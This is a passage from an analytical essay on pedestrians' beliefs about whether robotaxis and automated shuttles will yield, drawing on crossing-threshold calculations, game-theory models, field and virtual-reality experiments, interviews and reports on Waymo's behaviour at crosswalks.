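Suppose the gap is too short for her to cross unless the car slows down. Let B be what she gains by crossing now instead of waiting, C what she loses if the car hits her, and p the probability, in her view, that it yields. If waiting counts as zero, her expected gain from crossing is

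p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is greater than zero only if

p > C / (B + C)

With B = 1 and C = 1000, the threshold is 1000/1001, or 99.9%. A pedestrian who is 99% sure the car will yield should still wait, because her expected gain from crossing is 0.99 − 10, or about −9.

Even C = 1000 is low. If crossing now saves the pedestrian ten seconds, C = 1000 means that a collision is as bad for her as waiting 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. Most people would wait longer than that to avoid a broken leg. If C is a million, a collision is as bad as waiting nearly four months, and to cross she has to believe that the car fails to yield less than once in a million times.

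This explains why pedestrians wait even though human drivers almost always stop. If even one driver in a thousand is looking at a phone, crossing is not worth the risk. The same reasoning means that Millard-Ball's pedestrian must be more than 99.9% sure that the car has detected her, and more than 99.9% sure that it will stop if it has.

The calculation changes if she can step back. Let r be the probability that she gets out of the way in time when the car doesn't yield. If retreating costs her nothing, the expected loss when the car drives on falls from C to (1 − r) × C, and the threshold becomes

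p > (1 − r) × C / (B + (1 − r) × C)

| Chance she can step back in time | Expected loss if the car doesn't yield | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1000 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 99.0% |
| 99% | 10 | 90.9% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 50.0% |

(B = 1 and C = 1000 throughout.)

If she loses as much by stepping back as she would have gained by crossing, the last threshold rises from 50% to about 67%, and the others hardly change. A pedestrian one step from the kerb, with a clear view of the car, may well be in the last row, so she can test a car that she only half expects to stop. In the middle of the road, with traffic behind her, she is closer to the first row. Her belief that the car will stop can be strong enough to justify putting a foot on the road without being nearly strong enough to justify walking across.

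### Should a car sometimes refuse to yield?

Camara and Fox (2022), at the universities of Leeds and Lincoln, shared Millard-Ball's worry that pedestrians can exploit a driverless car, and asked how the car should drive if they can. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, they call the difficulty the freezing robot problem. A car that always yields makes no progress in a busy area once everybody learns that it will yield.

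The Sequential Chicken model divides the road into squares and time into turns. A pedestrian and a car approach the same square from different directions. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two. Each loses a little for every turn the journey takes, and a lot if they collide. The researchers find the best strategy by working backwards from the possible endings to calculate what each position is worth.

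*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models crossing as a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same square turn by turn. When they are equally far from it, the best strategy is to yield with some probability on each turn, and this probability rises as they get closer. If they can signal only through their positions, optimal play always leaves a small chance of a collision, which gives the pedestrian a reason to yield. She yields more often if a collision is worse for her than for the car.

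The formula for p suggests how small the threat could be. With B = 1 and C = 1000, a car would have to drive on slightly more than once in 1,001 crossings to make a purely selfish pedestrian wait. If C is a million, roughly once in a million would be enough. Ordinary faults in detection or prediction might already happen more often than that, so nobody would need to program a threat. But a pedestrian can't tell a failure rate of one in a thousand from zero by watching a few dozen cars, so she may behave as though there were no risk.

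Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical and look for milder penalties that a car could impose more often. They mention sounding the horn and spraying water at people who deliberately block the car, and they have explored driving close enough to make an over-assertive pedestrian uncomfortable. For this last idea, they use the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones of personal space, in which the personal zone is 0.45 to 1.2 metres from the body.

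A mild penalty has to be frequent to work. If a honk bothers the pedestrian twice as much as crossing benefits her, the car has to honk at more than half of such crossings to deter her. The penalty would also fall on people who were confused, slow or unable to see the car. Driving close to pedestrians is the worst of these ideas. At 10 km/h, a car with a half-second delay travels 1.4 metres before its brakes act, so it couldn't stop for somebody who stumbled 1.2 metres ahead of it.

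It isn't clear that people play this game. When Camara and Fox had pairs of people walk towards each other in a laboratory, only 11% of their actions departed from the model's best strategy. But in the best-fitting model, a collision was about as bad as losing three seconds. Somebody who saves one second by going first would then need to be just 75% sure that the other person will yield. Camara and Fox suggest that people treated the task as a competition in a safe room. In virtual reality, where the other party was a car, people put a nearly unlimited value on avoiding a collision.

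*Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compared four game-theoretic models of encounters between pedestrians and human drivers and concluded that the encounters don't follow the Nash equilibrium. Game theory is more useful here for working out which actions a belief would justify than for predicting what people will do.

### Do people expect an automated vehicle to stop?

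*Will It Yield* (Thellman, Marsja and colleagues, 2023) tested people's expectations of an automated shuttle bus. Participants watched videos of pedestrians and cyclists crossing the bus's path, imagined being the person crossing, and judged whether the bus would stop safely in front of them. They then reported whether it had behaved as they expected.

Participants expected the automated bus to brake safely in about two-thirds of the encounters, and more often for pedestrians than for cyclists. When they were wrong, they more often underestimated the bus than overestimated it. They did not believe an automated vehicle always yields. However, the two-thirds is an average over different encounters, so they could have been almost certain in some and doubtful in others. They were also judging whether the bus would stop in a way they considered safe, so a bus that stopped very close to someone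 might have counted as a failure.

By contrast, most of the pedestrians Bjørnskau and colleagues interviewed in Oslo in 2019 seem to have been fairly confident that automated shuttles would stop for them. These pedestrians met the shuttles regularly, and they generally disagreed with the statement "I am not sure if the AV shuttle will stop for me". Only 22 pedestrians answered, though, and the interviews took place in a shared pedestrian area where the shuttles moved at 5 to 7 km/h.

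De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, coded video of the Oslo shuttles at five places on their route, two of which had marked pedestrian crossings. Norwegian law required the shuttles, like all vehicles, to yield at these crossings. They yielded in 58 of 78 encounters (74%) at the first crossing and in 16 of 32 (50%) at the second. Human drivers, counted in eight hours of video from each place, yielded 69% of the time at the first crossing and 50% at the second, with no statistically significant difference from the shuttles at either.

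A pedestrian who expected the shuttle to behave like any other vehicle at these crossings would have predicted it better than one who believed it always yielded. The shuttles had a top speed of 18 km/h and a steward on board who could take over, so they are a poor guide to how often a robotaxi yields. But they show that an automated vehicle can be generally cautious and still break a rule pedestrians rely on. De Ceunynck and colleagues found few near-collisions and little sign that people took advantage of the shuttles' defensive driving.

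The law in Norway also depends on where the pedestrian is. Bjørnskau and colleagues explain that away from a marked crossing, the shuttle has the right of way. Pedestrians who believe the shuttle always yields therefore expect it to do more than obey the law. Someone could be right that it will stop for her at a crossing but wrong to expect the same twenty metres down the road.

### Fowler's crosswalk

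Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist who lives in San Francisco, tested Waymo's robotaxis at a marked crosswalk he used to get to work and take his children to the park. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarized his article in December 2024. Fowler would step onto the painted stripes, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it stopped. Within a week, he recorded more than a dozen that failed to yield, according to a passage quoted in *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. Some passed him while he was stuck on a small median halfway across.

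Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* gives more detail from his video. He tried to cross in front of Waymos more than 20 times, and they stopped about three times in ten. He tried crossing in heavy and light traffic, going with another person, and sticking one foot out, but couldn't work out why the cars stopped only some of the time. He could make a car stop by darting into the street.

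These are one man's attempts at one crosswalk. If he made 20 attempts and six cars stopped, the true rate there could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%, which is still far below "always". The speed limit on the road was 35 mph, and many human drivers didn't stop for him either, but he didn't publish a count that would allow a comparison. Friends told him that Waymos were too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools.

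Waymo said that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion, and consider the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars next to it aren't yielding. The company didn't admit to breaking any law, but acknowledged that it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians.

Fowler expected the car to stop because he was in a crosswalk and, as he understands California law, cars must always stop for a pedestrian in one. Waymo's software was instead estimating whether he was about to walk into the car's path. Under either rule the car stops for a pedestrian who strides across, but under Waymo's it may not stop for one who takes a step and then stands still.

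A pedestrian who cautiously takes one step and waits for a robotaxi to slow down looks much like someone who isn't going to cross, so the car may keep going. If she learns from this that only sudden movement works, that is a dangerous lesson, because darting out leaves the car less room to stop and gives her less chance to step back.

By the threshold formula, Fowler's test is safe only under narrow conditions. If the car yields 30% of the time, B is 1 and C is 1000, stepping out is worthwhile only if the pedestrian fails to get clear less than once in every 2,300 times the car doesn't stop. That seems achievable for an alert adult at the edge of the pavement, but relying on it with a pushchair would be reckless.

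Waymo's rule about adjacent cars has a plausible safety reason. On a road with two lanes in the same direction, a car that stops for a pedestrian can hide her from a driver in the next lane, and she may walk out in front of that driver believing the traffic has stopped. But Phil Koopman, who researches automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the robotaxis should stop, because a conspicuous stop for someone standing on the road at a marked crosswalk might encourage other drivers to stop too. Under Waymo's rule, a pedestrian has to predict what nearby drivers will do to know whether the robotaxi will stop.

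Waymo's crash record doesn't show whether its cars yield to pedestrians. According to Slashdot's summary, the company reported 57% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That count excludes cases where a car drives past a waiting pedestrian without hitting them, so a fleet could have an excellent crash record and still often fail to yield.

### When an update changes the rules

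A year after Fowler's test, Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo had deliberately made its cars less timid. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said the company needed this to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Such passivity is a practical form of the freezing robot problem.

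Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, was in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo when the car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. "I was taken off guard," he said, and he guessed that Waymo had reprogrammed its cars to be more aggressive. Ludwick's account supports his guess about the general direction of the changes, although Waymo didn't comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking. A car that pulls away once a pedestrian has left its path may be driving safely, and many human drivers do the same. But a pedestrian who expects a Waymo to wait until he reaches the far kerb might turn back for a dropped phone and step into the car's path.

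Bindley's report also describes Waymos bending traffic rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick said that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules can conflict. For example, a car shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but it also shouldn't obstruct traffic behind a stopped delivery truck, so Waymos now cross the line to get past, as a human driver would. Pedestrians who assume that a Waymo always follows the law so have too simple a model of it, even where Waymo's choice is sensible.

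Bindley calls the earlier Waymos the most polite drivers on the road and describes them letting other cars go first at stop signs. Fowler made his recordings in the same city, before the software change she reports. Both accounts can be true if the cars yielded to other vehicles at slow intersections but drove past waiting pedestrians on a 35 mph road. A pedestrian who had seen Waymos yield at stop signs and expected them to yield at Fowler's crosswalk would have been wrong even before the software changed.

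Human driving habits change too, but usually more slowly. In Scientific American's example, residents of Rome walk calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate, because they know when local drivers will yield. A robotaxi company can change the behaviour of its whole fleet with an update. The cars look the same afterwards, so a pedestrian who predicted them accurately one day can be wrong the next.

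*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls in November 2026 that each appear to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to. Waymo had fixed one of the problems through software before it filed the recall notice. A pedestrian could in principle look up the public record of a recall, but she can't tell by looking at a car which version of the software it is running.

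Updates can also make the cars yield more often. Fowler's figure of three in ten describes the software of late 2024, and Waymo may have improved its cars' behaviour at crosswalks since then. If so, a pedestrian who still expects the cars to ignore her would wait for some that would have stopped.

Frequent software updates make the 99.9% threshold nearly impossible to reach through personal experience. If a pedestrian has seen a robotaxi yield n times in a row, the statistical rule of three puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 3/n. To get that down to one in a thousand, she would have to see robotaxis yield 3,000 times in a row. At two encounters a day, this would take more than four years, and the count would only be valid if the software had behaved the same way throughout.

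## Do people cross differently in front of a driverless car?

If beliefs about driverless cars affect how people cross, people should behave differently in front of a driverless car than in front of an ordinary one. The obvious way to test this is to send a car with no driver down a street and film the people who walk in front of it. In 2015, Californian law still required a person in the driver's seat, so researchers at Stanford University disguised the driver as a car seat to make the car look driverless.

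### Hiding the driver

For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues made a Volkswagen look driverless by disguising its driver as a car seat. The driver wore a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, looked out through black fabric, and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car also had dummy sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". The researchers filmed 67 people encountering it on campus, 49 where a car park exit crosses a pavement and 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, and 26 thought it was driving itself.

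Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided the car by walking around it. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later, and briefly set off again just as people were about to cross. Others slowed down or paused when the car set off again, and looked again for a driver. "It intended to start, so I stopped and waited," one said.

Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that most people behave normally in front of a driverless car unless it does something odd. The two exceptions among 67 people amount to 3%, though with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 10%. The researchers judged by eye what was normal because they didn't film an ordinary car at the same places. Pedestrians also had the right of way at the car park exit, where every car has to stop, so they didn't need any special belief about automation to walk in front of this one. The study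 didn't test which gaps in traffic people would accept, such as four seconds or six.

The interviews suggest that people had mixed beliefs and crossed anyway. One person who had walked in front of the car said the risk was higher than they had realised "because nobody is behind the wheel", but that a computer doesn't make human errors. Another was upset when the car crept forward, but less upset than they would have been with a human driver, because they found the idea of an autonomous car interesting.

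### From Mexico City to the Netherlands

Researchers then used the seat costume in other countries. *¡Vamos!* (2018) compares 113 pedestrians in Mexico City with 81 in Colima, a smaller coastal city. People in Mexico City more often kept up their pace and crossed in front of the car, while people in Colima more often stopped. Some pedestrians in Mexico City nudged their friends towards the car for fun, according to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public's Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*. People in a dense capital may be more willing to walk in front of any car, so the difference between the cities may not come from beliefs about automation.

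Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, observed 130 people in the Netherlands encountering either an apparently driverless car or an ordinary one. Pedestrians changed their behaviour when they could see no driver. People in groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than people on their own did, but looked at the ordinary car for less time. Perhaps people in a group normally rely on one another to watch the traffic, but point out a car with an empty driver's seat to their friends. Looking for longer may mean that people are wary or just curious. Companions could also affect how people cross, since someone can follow a friend into the road without any belief about the car, but we can't tell from looking times whether they did.

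Li and colleagues also showed videos of such cars to 101 people online. These people were less likely than those in the street to believe that the car was autonomous, and only noticing that the driver was missing significantly predicted belief. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports a field study in everyday traffic in which the empty seat surprised some pedestrians and others didn't notice it. All of them crossed in front of the car, which had no special signals. This is good evidence that a car's motion can be enough for a routine crossing, but weak evidence that beliefs make no difference, because someone who waits a second longer before crossing still counts as having crossed.

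### Twenty scenarios and a newspaper

To find out whether people want a longer gap, researchers have to control the car's approach and record when each person decides. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues did this on a closed road in Delft, the Netherlands, with 24 people aged 19 to 30. The researchers didn't mention automation beforehand. Each participant stood with their back to the road until the car was 70 metres away, then turned round and walked to the kerb. Participants stepped forward at the first moment they would cross and stepped back at the last moment they still would. The ethics committees didn't allow anybody to step onto the road.

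The car, a white Toyota Prius, slowed from 25 km/h to between 10 and 15 km/h by the time it was about 20 metres away, and then either stopped or drove past. It came from the left or the right and had one of five appearances, which made 20 scenarios. Each participant went through all of them once, in random order. The critical gap was the car's distance when the participant stepped back, or that distance divided by the car's speed.

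| How the car was driven and what people saw | Speed at step back | Critical gap, distance | Critical gap, time | Stress (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel; attentive driver | 16.1 km/h | 25.8 m | 5.6 s | 2.8 |
| Joystick; attentive driver | 11.6 km/h | 23.1 m | 7.4 s | 2.4 |
| Joystick; driver reading a newspaper | 11.9 km/h | 23.8 m | 7.3 s | 2.8 |
| Joystick; inattentive driver, "self-driving" on bonnet and door | 11.9 km/h | 23.5 m | 7.6 s | 2.8 |
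| Joystick; inattentive driver, "self-driving" on roof | 12.3 km/h | 23.9 m | 7.1 s | 2.5 |

(Each figure is the average of the results for approaches from the left and from the right. Distances are from GPS.)

The car in the top row went faster because the joystick made it hard to change speed, so only the other four rows can be compared fairly. Their critical gaps differ by at most half a second and by less than a metre. Neither these differences nor those in stress are statistically significant. A man reading a newspaper at the wheel, or a roof sign labelling the car as self-driving, had no detectable effect on when people stepped back.

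The top row still shows that people let the faster car come almost exactly as close in metres as the slower ones, although it would have reached them nearly two seconds sooner. They seem to have judged the gap mainly by distance, as the people who crossed early in the Leeds simulator did.

Participants gave two different accounts of their decisions. After each scenario, an interviewer asked what they had taken into account. Of their 736 answers, 240 were about speed, 204 about distance and only 28 about eye contact. At the end, the researchers asked directly about the car's appearance. Fourteen of the 20 people who had noticed the signs said the signs had influenced them, and 19 of the 20 who had seen the driver reading said this had influenced them. Six said they had stepped back earlier because of it. One had let the car come closer, assuming that a self-driving car always yields.

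### Could the experiment have found a modest effect?

The smallest average difference between two kinds of car that an experiment like this has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × s × √(2(1 − r) / n)

where s is the standard deviation of people's critical gaps, r is the correlation between the same person's gaps for the two cars, and n is the number of people. Here s was about 1.5 seconds and n was 24. The correlation isn't in the published tables, but if it was 0.5, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.9 seconds. Gill and colleagues found that the self-driving label cost a car about 0.4 seconds' worth of comfort. If critical gaps shifted by that much, the Delft experiment had only about one chance in four of finding it.

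Participants' disbelief would also make any difference in how they crossed harder to detect. Of the 20 people whose answers were audible on the recordings, nine thought that a person had driven the car every time, eight thought that it had sometimes driven itself, one thought that it always had, and two weren't sure. Only the eight who thought that the driving varied had reason to treat some cars as automated and others as not. If each of them wanted an extra second in front of an automated car and nobody else did, the average would rise by only 0.4 seconds.

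Participants who said the newspaper had made them step back earlier may therefore have been right. If six of 24 people step back a second earlier and the rest don't change, the average moves by a quarter of a second, which is far too little for this experiment to detect. Opposite reactions would also cancel out in the average. Seven people said the signs had made them more doubtful or careful, and three said they had expected the car to stop for them. Strong reactions in both directions should have made the critical gaps vary more. The gaps did vary more for the car with signs on its bonnet and door (a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, against about 1.5 for the car with an attentive driver), but not for the car with the roof sign, which people found clearer.

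The result for trust has the same problem. People who trusted self-driving cars more had shorter critical gaps, with a correlation of −0.33, but with 24 people a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.33 would take around 70 people. The experiment makes it unlikely that an automated appearance changes the average critical gap by two seconds, but it can't rule out a change of half a second, in which time a car at 36 km/h travels five metres.

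### Recognising an automated vehicle

In *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality* (2019), Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues showed 55 people, also in Delft, panoramic videos of a street in a headset. Either a Volvo or a boxy automated shuttle, which looks unlike an ordinary car, approached at 10 or 20 km/h. The video stopped when the vehicle was two or four seconds away, and participants had to say immediately whether they would cross.

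Participants said they would cross in front of the Volvo about as often as the shuttle (55.2% of trials versus 54.6%, excluding trials in which the shuttle displayed a sign). As in the Prius experiment, distance mattered more than time. When a slow vehicle and a fast one would take equally long to arrive, people were less willing to cross in front of the slow one because it was nearer.

Only 32 of the 55 people knew that the shuttle was automated. They were less willing to cross, saying yes in 51.9% of trials, compared with 58.7% for the others. After Nuñez Velasco and colleagues adjusted for trust and other differences, the odds that this group would cross were about half those of the others, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.98 times. Yet this group trusted automated vehicles more than the others did. Perhaps people who follow the technology know its current limits but trust that it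 will improve.

The people who recognised the shuttle may simply be more careful about crossing in front of any vehicle. The two percentages cover all the trials, including those with the Volvo, and the researchers found no sign that recognition mattered more for the shuttle than for the Volvo. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the belief itself made people cautious.

### Sixty people with a train to catch

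Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker (2020), in *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles*, did find an effect of vehicle type, but in the opposite direction. Sixty people pressed a computer key to send a figure across a one-lane road to a station, where a train would leave 15 seconds after it arrived. The researchers told them that black cars had no driver and cars of other colours did. Every car approached at 40 km/h and was three, five or seven seconds away when the figure reached the kerb.

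Participants crossed before the car had stopped in 70.0% of the trials with automated cars and 62.8% of those with human drivers. The true difference is probably larger, because people crossed more readily at zebra crossings, which were present in half of the trials with human drivers but only a third of those with automated cars. A simple correction for this gives a difference of about 11 percentage points. Crossing rose from 33.3% when the car was three seconds away to 76.3% when it was five seconds away, or about 21 points per second. Telling people that a car had no driver therefore had about the same effect as the car being half a second farther away.

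This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people take more chances with automated cars, but it may not reflect beliefs they held before the session. The automated cars gave way in six of their nine scenarios and the cars with drivers in three of their six, so participants could have learned during the session that the black, automated cars gave way more often.

The participants also had little to lose, since the screen just turned red if a car hit the figure. In a second experiment, in which every car was automated, cars hit the figure in 17 of 720 encounters, or about one in 42. At that rate, someone who met two robotaxis a day would be hit about once every three weeks. Fourteen of the 17 collisions happened on a zebra crossing when the car was three seconds away. Razmi Rad and colleagues think that people expected the car to give way there, so participants seem to have acted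 on a belief about the rules.

People who knew more about automated vehicles crossed more often. Those who had heard of them only once or twice crossed early in 55.8% of trials, compared with 73.3% for those who followed their development. But in the virtual-reality study, people who recognised the shuttle crossed less. Both results have the same weakness, because these percentages also include the trials with ordinary cars. The least familiar group also had only eight people, so a few bold or timid individuals could produce the pattern.

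### Trusting people and rule-breakers

Razmi Rad and colleagues also examined what kinds of people cross early. Before the experiments, participants answered 13 questions about their habits and opinions, such as whether they cross when the pedestrian light is red. The researchers used a statistical method to group answers that tended to go together into three traits: willingness to take risks and break rules, trust in automated vehicles, and absent-mindedness.

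Neither a tendency to break rules nor trust in the cars had a significant effect on early crossing in a model that allowed for some people generally crossing more readily than others. Rule-breakers and people who trusted the cars did cross early more often, and absent-minded people didn't, but these effects were significant only in a model that treated every crossing as independent. Each person made 15 crossings in the first experiment, so that model counts one person's habit of crossing early as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

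In the second experiment, rule-breakers were more likely to step out in front of a car that was not going to yield, forcing it to stop. Razmi Rad and colleagues take this as support for Millard-Ball's prediction that people will exploit cautious cars. The result shows more specifically that some people will, mostly those who already cross against a red light. Only 15 of the 60 participants thought that a driverless car should stop for them everywhere.

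### What people say they would do

Researchers who ask people about crossing instead of observing them often use the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they feel they have. *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022) adds trust to these factors. In its questionnaire, people expressed a stronger intention to cross in front of fully automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones in some but not all risky situations. People who trusted the vehicles more had stronger intentions to cross.

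These links are probably weaker in the street than in questionnaires. Each person answers all the questions in one sitting, and someone who has just ticked "I trust automated vehicles" will want their next answer to be consistent. In the virtual-reality study, people's sense of control correlated at 0.74 with their willingness to cross, but they reported both moments apart, about the same three-second clip. Saying that a crossing would be easy is also close to saying that one would cross.

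The way researchers present a crossing can also change which vehicle people prefer to cross in front of. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues describe an experiment by Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018) that presented the same crossings as text, animated video and virtual reality. Most people preferred to cross in front of the automated vehicle in virtual reality, but not in the other two versions. The automated and ordinary vehicles appeared at different kinds of junction, so the experiment can't show which vehicle people prefer, but it does show that the preference depends on the medium.

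People were more cautious in a small 2015 Swedish experiment, described by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, than in the questionnaires. Thirteen people encountered a car that appeared to be automated on a real road. All said they would cross if the driver made eye contact, but most said they would not if the driver was distracted or missing. People thinking about automation in general may remember that it prevents drunk driving, but they are more likely to wonder whether the car has detected them when they see an empty driver's seat.

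*Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) recommends that cities use proven street designs if people who expect cars to slow down for them start to jaywalk more. The benefits of these designs don't depend on what pedestrians believe. A narrower road, for instance, takes less time to cross whether or not the person crossing trusts the car.

### What residents of robotaxi cities report

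All of these participants were imagining an automated vehicle or meeting a simulated one, usually for the first time. For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars were already on the streets. Most of those who gave details met the cars on foot at least once a week. Fifty of the 52 mentioned the sensors as a way to recognise the cars, though seven said they had confused the cars with ride-hailing or mapping vehicles. The disbelief that weakened the Prius experiment is therefore probably a smaller problem in these cities.

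Of the 52 people interviewed, 19 said they were more cautious, hesitant or defensive around driverless cars, and 17 said they waited and let the cars pass. Ten described taking advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down, crossing recklessly or deliberately stepping in front of them. The counts include only people who brought up a behaviour in open conversation, so the 33 who didn't mention being cautious may also have been cautious. One person could also mention several behaviours. Many interviewees also spoke as drivers or cyclists, and one cyclist had fun riding slower and slower in front of a Cruise driverless car until it stopped.

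Both cautious and bold pedestrians mostly explained their behavior by what they thought the car could detect. One said, "I feel like I'm not going to be spotted in a crosswalk." Another stopped and waited for a driverless car at night because it was dark. Someone who cut in front of the cars explained, "They're going to stop for me because they see you". If the earlier evidence on sensors is right, the person who waited was worried about darkness, which lidar handles well, and the person who cut in was right about being detected but was only assuming that the car would stop.

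People who took advantage of the cars had often tested them by bluffing rather than committing to a crossing. One would wait until the last moment and then step off the kerb: "If you try to bluff them, you can make them stop". Bluffing takes much less certainty than crossing because the person can still step back. It also doesn't show that the car yields to somebody who is waiting.

Nineteen interviewees expressed trust that the cars would recognise people and respond safely, and 19 expressed distrust. Twenty-five had felt unsafe, or less safe than with human drivers, while 20 felt safe or safer. Nordhoff and colleagues also report that 23 thought the cars drove much as humans do and therefore treated them as ordinary traffic. This may be the most common reason why beliefs about automation have no visible effect.

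The interviews show that pedestrians are sometimes cautious around driverless cars and sometimes exploit them, and why, but not how often they do either. Seven of the 52 people interviewed came from an internet forum for self-driving car enthusiasts, and two more were found through those seven. People also tend to remember tricking a robotaxi better than the many times they waited for one to pass. Video counts are a better measure of frequency, and the Oslo recordings showed little sign that people exploited the shuttles there.

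### Why beliefs, intentions and crossings disagree

Beliefs about automation can change whether a person crosses only when the gap in traffic is close to the smallest one they will accept, called their critical gap. Suppose that critical gaps are normally distributed with a mean of five seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that trusting the car shortens everyone's critical gap by half a second.

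| Time to arrival | Cross without the belief | Cross with the belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| 3.5 s | 16% | 25% | 9 points |
| 5 s | 50% | 63% | 13 points |
| 6.5 s | 84% | 91% | 7 points |
| 8 s | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

Nearly everybody waits when the gap before the car arrives is two seconds, and nearly everybody crosses when it is eight, whatever they think of the car. A study of people walking in front of a car that has already stopped is like the eight-second case. Even with a five-second gap, researchers would need to watch about 220 people in front of each kind of car to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them. If only half of the people realised that the car was automated, researchers would need about 900 for each kind. None of the hidden-driver studies was close to that size.

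Questionnaires exaggerate the effect of believing that a car is driverless. Respondents see no moving car, and the words "fully automated" are almost the only difference between questions, so people base their answers on them. At the kerb, pedestrians can also see how far away the car is. In every experiment that varied distance, it had a much larger effect than those words or an empty driver's seat. A belief can therefore influence crossing and still be hard to detect.

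Whether people cross differently also depends on the risk they face. Participants in a questionnaire or an animated simulation aren't hurt if they wrongly expect a robotaxi to stop. On a real road, they need to be more than 99.9% sure that it will stop before they cross. If trust rises from 80% to 95%, questionnaire responses will change a lot, but a sensible pedestrian will still wait for a gap.

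People's explanations of their own behaviour are another source of disagreement. The Delft participants mentioned speed and distance when an interviewer asked an open question, and the newspaper when asked about it. Both accounts may be true. Speed and distance probably determined most of their decisions, while the newspaper may have made people uneasy or made them look twice without changing how they walked. Recording whether people step back from the kerb doesn't capture second glances, and the Dutch hidden-driver study did find a difference in those.

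## How do beliefs change with repeated encounters and after a failure?

People in cities with robotaxis may meet the cars every week, so they have many chances to correct their first beliefs. Knowing how much a single encounter should change a belief helps in judging how well they do this.

### How much should one encounter count?

Suppose a pedestrian wants to estimate how often robotaxis yield to her at a particular crossing. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), can represent her belief by spreading it over every possible yield rate from 0 to 100%. Its average is a / (a + b). She adds 1 to a whenever a car yields and 1 to b whenever one doesn't, so a + b measures how much evidence, real or assumed, her belief rests on.

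A newcomer with no idea how the cars behave can start from Beta(1, 1), under which every yield rate is equally likely. A resident with firm opinions might start from Beta(90, 10), as though she had already seen 90 yields and 10 failures. Each then sees nine cars yield and a tenth drive past.

| | Newcomer | Resident |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Beta(1, 1): 50% | Beta(90, 10): 90% |
| After nine yields | Beta(10, 1): 10/11 = 90.9% | Beta(99, 10): 99/109 = 90.8% |
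| After one failure | Beta(10, 2): 10/12 = 83.3% | Beta(99, 11): 99/110 = 90.0% |

After nine yields, the two women expect almost the same thing of the next car. The failure then lowers the newcomer's estimate by 7.6 percentage points and the resident's by only 0.8. A researcher who asked both for an estimate just before the failure could not have predicted this difference from their answers.

A strong belief can be inaccurate. If the resident got hers from newspapers and the cars at her crossing yield only 30% of the time, as they did for the columnist Geoffrey Fowler, she would need about 200 encounters before her estimate of how often they yield fell to 50%.

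Each woman needs about ten more yields to return to the belief she held before the failure. In general, undoing a failure takes a / b yields, where a and b are the counts just before the failure. Somebody who thought that failures were one in a thousand should therefore need about a thousand encounters to recover fully.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than people might think. If cars fail to yield 10% of the time, the chance that 30 in a row will yield is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty encounters without a failure are therefore barely compatible with a failure rate near 10%, which is the approximate 95% upper limit given by the rule of three (3/30). If the failure rate is 2%, the chance of a perfect run of 30 is about 55%.

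The arithmetic also holds only if the encounters are alike and the pedestrian can tell a yield from a failure. Thirty yields on dry afternoons are weak evidence that a car will yield on a wet night. If she always waits for a long gap, she never finds out whether the cars would have stopped for her, so she can stay overly cautious for years. A pedestrian who steps out learns faster, but she risks being hit if a car fails to yield.

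The pedestrian could allow for software updates by giving older encounters less weight, for example by multiplying a and b by 0.9 before she adds each new encounter. Her belief would then adjust as the cars change, but it would never be based on more than about ten encounters' worth of evidence, which is far too little to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%.

### Trust after a few crossings

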